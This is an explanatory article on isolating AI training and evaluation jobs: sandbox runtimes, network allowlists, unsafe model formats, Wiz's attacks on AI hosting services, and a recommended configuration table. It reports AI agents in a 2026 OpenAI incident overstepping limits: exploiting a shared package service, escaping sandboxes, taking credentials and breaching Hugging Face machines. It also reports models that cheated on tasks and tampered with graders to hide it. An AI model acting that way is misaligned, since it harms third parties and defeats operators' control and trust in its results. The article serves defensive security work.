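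AWS's *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, a reference design for running AI agents on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, combines gVisor with a network allowlist and a separate cloud role for the agent. An agent that looks up an unlisted domain name gets an empty answer, and if it skips the lookup and connects straight to an unlisted address, a network filter drops the connection. The design includes a test that tries both routes and checks that permitted work, such as installing a package, still succeeds.

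Code can still send stolen data to an approved destination. Maiti's allowlist for research agents includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. A package containing its own GitHub key could upload data there without using the agent's credentials. To prevent this, the operator would have to check which account each request uses, as well as where it goes.

Limiting the upload rate helps protect large files. At 1 MB per second, copying the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model takes almost four hours, and copying 1 TB takes more than 11 days, which gives operators time to detect the transfer through monitoring. The limit doesn't protect a 1,000-character token, which can be uploaded in about a millisecond. RDMA traffic bypasses rules in the host's kernel, so the network hardware has to limit it separately.

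### Altered results and saved models

A job can also do harm through the files it is supposed to produce. Suppose the poisoned package hides code in the final model, which the job saves in the pickle format. When an evaluation job with access to confidential test questions later loads the file in another sandbox, the hidden code runs with that job's permissions, without breaking either sandbox.

Saving models as safetensors, a format that holds numbers and descriptions but no code, prevents a saved model from running code when a later job loads it. Scanning pickle files is a weaker alternative because a scanner can miss malicious code. Operators can also have a trusted service sign each output, so that later jobs load only unmodified files from known jobs. A signature doesn't rule out tampering during the job itself, because the service would also sign weights that a malicious package had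 altered during training.

The job can falsify its own test scores too, so a separate job should evaluate the model on data that the training job couldn't read. This matters for AI agents even without a poisoned package. OpenAI found that some of its models cheated on a task and then tried to hide it by tampering with their outputs or putting code into the container that graded them. The record tampering that OpenAI observed didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

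### Services outside the boundary

Most of these controls concern services that the job reaches from inside the sandbox. Google Cloud warns that databases, APIs, other containers and storage drivers run outside the sandbox, and that operators have to protect each one separately.

The warning also covers the code that reads file systems, such as Linux's ext4, when a job uses a mounted volume. Google Cloud recommends running storage drivers in a container with as few permissions as possible.

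### Three AI services that Wiz tested

In 2024, Wiz published research on three services that run customers' AI code. In all three, what the code could reach mattered at least as much as any escape from the sandbox.

Wiz uploaded a model in pickle format to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the model ran code when the site loaded it. Hugging Face scanned such files and flagged dangerous ones, but still ran them. From inside the container, Wiz could query the metadata service and obtain the host's identity credential, which let it read the cluster's secrets. Wiz's summary mentions container escape techniques, but the route it describes depended on this credential, not on a kernel flaw.

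Wiz also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting customers' applications. The running application was well isolated, but the earlier step that built its container image could read and overwrite other customers' images in a shared registry. Wiz recommended requiring authentication for the registry and using a setting that stops metadata replies from reaching containers. Hugging Face reported it had resolved all the issues and further isolated the areas where models run. It kept supporting pickle because many people still use it.

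Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* covers Replicate, another service that runs models for customers. Wiz's container had no special access to the host and no Kubernetes account, but it shared a network with a neighbouring container that had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of many customers' requests. Wiz used that connection to redirect a request from another of its own accounts and change the answer. An attacker could have read or altered other customers' prompts and results. According to Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's own account, the company deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours. It encrypted internal traffic and removed some network privileges from model containers.

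Wiz later reached a central queue at Replicate again, this time by escaping its container through the flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit. Ben Sasson and Riancho explain that the escape gave Wiz access to the host's files, and a password in those files let it reach the queue. The escape was serious mainly because the host held a credential for a service that many customers shared.

The most damaging case was SAP AI Core, the business software company's service for training and running models. In Wiz's *SAPwned*, the starting point was an ordinary training job, which runs the customer's code by design. A proxy in the job's pod blocked most network traffic, but SAP's checks had missed two settings that let Wiz get round it. Wiz then found several internal services that asked for no password:

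- a logging service whose settings included AWS keys;
- six file shares containing customers' code and training data;
- a deployment service that let Wiz make itself administrator of the whole cluster.

As administrator, Wiz could read customers' cloud credentials, including some for systems outside SAP. It reported the problems in January 2024. SAP issued a first fix in February, but Wiz bypassed it with two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May. Wiz concluded that SAP had treated its internal network as trusted, and that requiring passwords on those services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

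Running these jobs under gVisor or Kata would probably not have prevented the access that Wiz gained without escaping. Wiz reached the metadata service and the internal services over the network, which a sandboxed job can also use. At Replicate and SAP, the neighbouring container or proxy was in the same pod as Wiz's code, so it would have been in the same sandbox. Operators should therefore enforce network rules outside the pod.

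### OpenAI's package service

In a larger case in 2026, OpenAI ran training and evaluation jobs in containers on a research cluster and kept many of them off the internet. To let jobs install packages, it gave them access to Artifactory, a self-hosted package service with internet access. Many jobs used the same Artifactory credential.

In May, a training task required an AI agent to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them. Within days, agents in separate jobs were leaving each other requests in Artifactory's files. This required no exploit, because a shared credential let them write there. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send internet requests through Artifactory.

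OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the service in early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new jobs, then resumed testing its models' hacking abilities. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only by using another flaw in Artifactory, the shared service.

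The agents were looking for answers to their test, and some guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that ran code on one machine. From there, the agents took cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several clusters. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

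The agents launched part of this attack from a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company that sells sandboxes. The application required no login, and the agents gained root inside its container. Modal confirmed that its isolation held, which protected Modal and its other customers. But the container could still connect to the internet, so the agents could use it to attack Hugging Face.

Shared storage also caused problems inside OpenAI. One job replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with its own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the cache. They used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory, then took control of a Kubernetes cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*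 (2026) reports that the agents reached credentials for several internal systems.

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that Artifactory's next security release listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. But some routes needed no new flaw. In notes on a talk by OpenAI, Willison reports that agents also took credentials from the metadata service and used service accounts with too many permissions.

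The July events are weak evidence of how often ordinary experiments would go wrong, because the agents' task was to exploit software and OpenAI had switched off many safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and tools in its public products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The May events are more worrying for a typical cluster because they began with routine tasks that the agents couldn't complete as intended.

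### What developers and advisers recommend

OpenAI had described many of the right controls two years earlier in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which outlined the security of its training supercomputers. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the measures for unreleased weights included approval by several people for access, private network links, restrictions on outbound traffic and undisclosed ways of detecting theft.

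The 2026 incident shows that an outbound restriction is only as strong as the services it permits, not that these measures are useless. A list with one approved destination gave agents access to the whole internet because that destination would fetch things for them.

After the incident, OpenAI required a microVM for every job on the affected research platform, removed Artifactory from it, and at first blocked all outbound access. High-risk jobs now have two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges. The changes took considerable time and computing power. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and it estimates that monitoring models takes about 20% as much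 computing power as running them.

In a report on protecting model weights from theft, the research organisation RAND argued that adequate security would need much more investment, starting immediately. It recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights. The example job's checkpoint directory does the opposite, because each script run adds a reader and often another copy.

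NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* promotes OpenShell, a sandbox that limits an agent's files, sends its network traffic through a proxy and can hide the credentials for a model service. These are the right controls to combine with GPU access. However, OpenShell exposes the GPU device inside a container, so a flaw in NVIDIA's driver could let an agent gain privileges through the GPU, which NVIDIA claims can't happen.

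AWS explains its trade-offs more clearly. Its reference design lists what each runtime does and doesn't protect against, and states that the operator has to trust the code in gVisor's sentry. However, it overstates Firecracker's protection by counting hardware side channels among the attacks that a microVM stops, since some processor flaws leak data between guests.

### Why the boundary still matters

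Sandboxing still matters even if the easiest theft doesn't require escaping the sandbox, because credential controls depend on the sandbox boundary. The host's kernel enforces read-only mounts and some of the network rules, so code that takes over the host can ignore them.

While the sandbox holds, the job in the example can reach one token, one directory and a network connection. After an escape, it can also reach the other team's token and checkpoints, along with any credentials the host uses to manage storage and start jobs. A sandbox limits a job to the access it was granted. Narrow credentials reduce that access, but they can't stop the job from going beyond it.

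In OpenAI's incident on 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container and become root on the host machine. From there they could move through connected systems. A separate kernel for that container might have contained them, and installing the available update would have closed that route.

Network rules should also exist outside the machine that runs the job. By 9 July the agent controlled the virtual machine, so any rule inside it would have been useless, but the outer control still refused the connection. That control worked until the agent found a way through Artifactory.

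An operator who can't do everything at once should start by restricting access. Removing a token or directory that a job doesn't need takes almost no effort, doesn't slow training, and helps protect against insiders, poisoned packages and careless scripts. The operator should then add a sandbox before the cluster runs unreviewed code.

### Where each kind of job can run

The jobs that need the most valuable weights are also the hardest to sandbox, because they use many GPUs and fast networks. Operators can partly avoid this problem by first running an agent's script on one GPU with a small public model. Once the script works, they can pin the version of every package and move the script to a larger job.

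A package can pass a test and still be harmful, since hostile code can stay inactive until it finds something worth stealing. The larger job therefore still needs strict outbound network rules and a package mirror that can't fetch from the internet on request, so a separate process has to copy approved packages into the mirror.

The example job belongs in the last row of the table because it runs on two hosts. If Kata is too slow for it, the operator can use ordinary containers on hosts reserved for one team. An escape could then expose that team's work, but no other team's jobs would be on the same machine. This is acceptable only for reviewed code on hosts that hold no credentials that give access to other teams' systems.

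| Job | Runtime | Files and credentials | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small untrusted tests | gVisor or a Firecracker microVM on a machine without GPUs; gVisor with a whole GPU if the test needs one | Public or invented data, a small public model and no token | The package mirror only |
| Single-GPU runs | Kata with passthrough, or gVisor for short runs | One dataset and one starting model, both read-only; an empty output folder; a short-lived token for these alone | Approved storage and the package mirror |
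| Whole-node runs | Kata with all eight GPUs in one guest | The same, with weights from one team at most; a separate job checks the outputs | Approved storage; packages already installed |
| Multi-node training | Kata with its own network cards, if tests show acceptable speed; otherwise ordinary containers on hosts reserved for one team | Only the weights in training and their data; reviewed code with fixed package versions; signed outputs that a separate job checks | Approved storage and the job's other hosts, on a separate RDMA partition; no internet |
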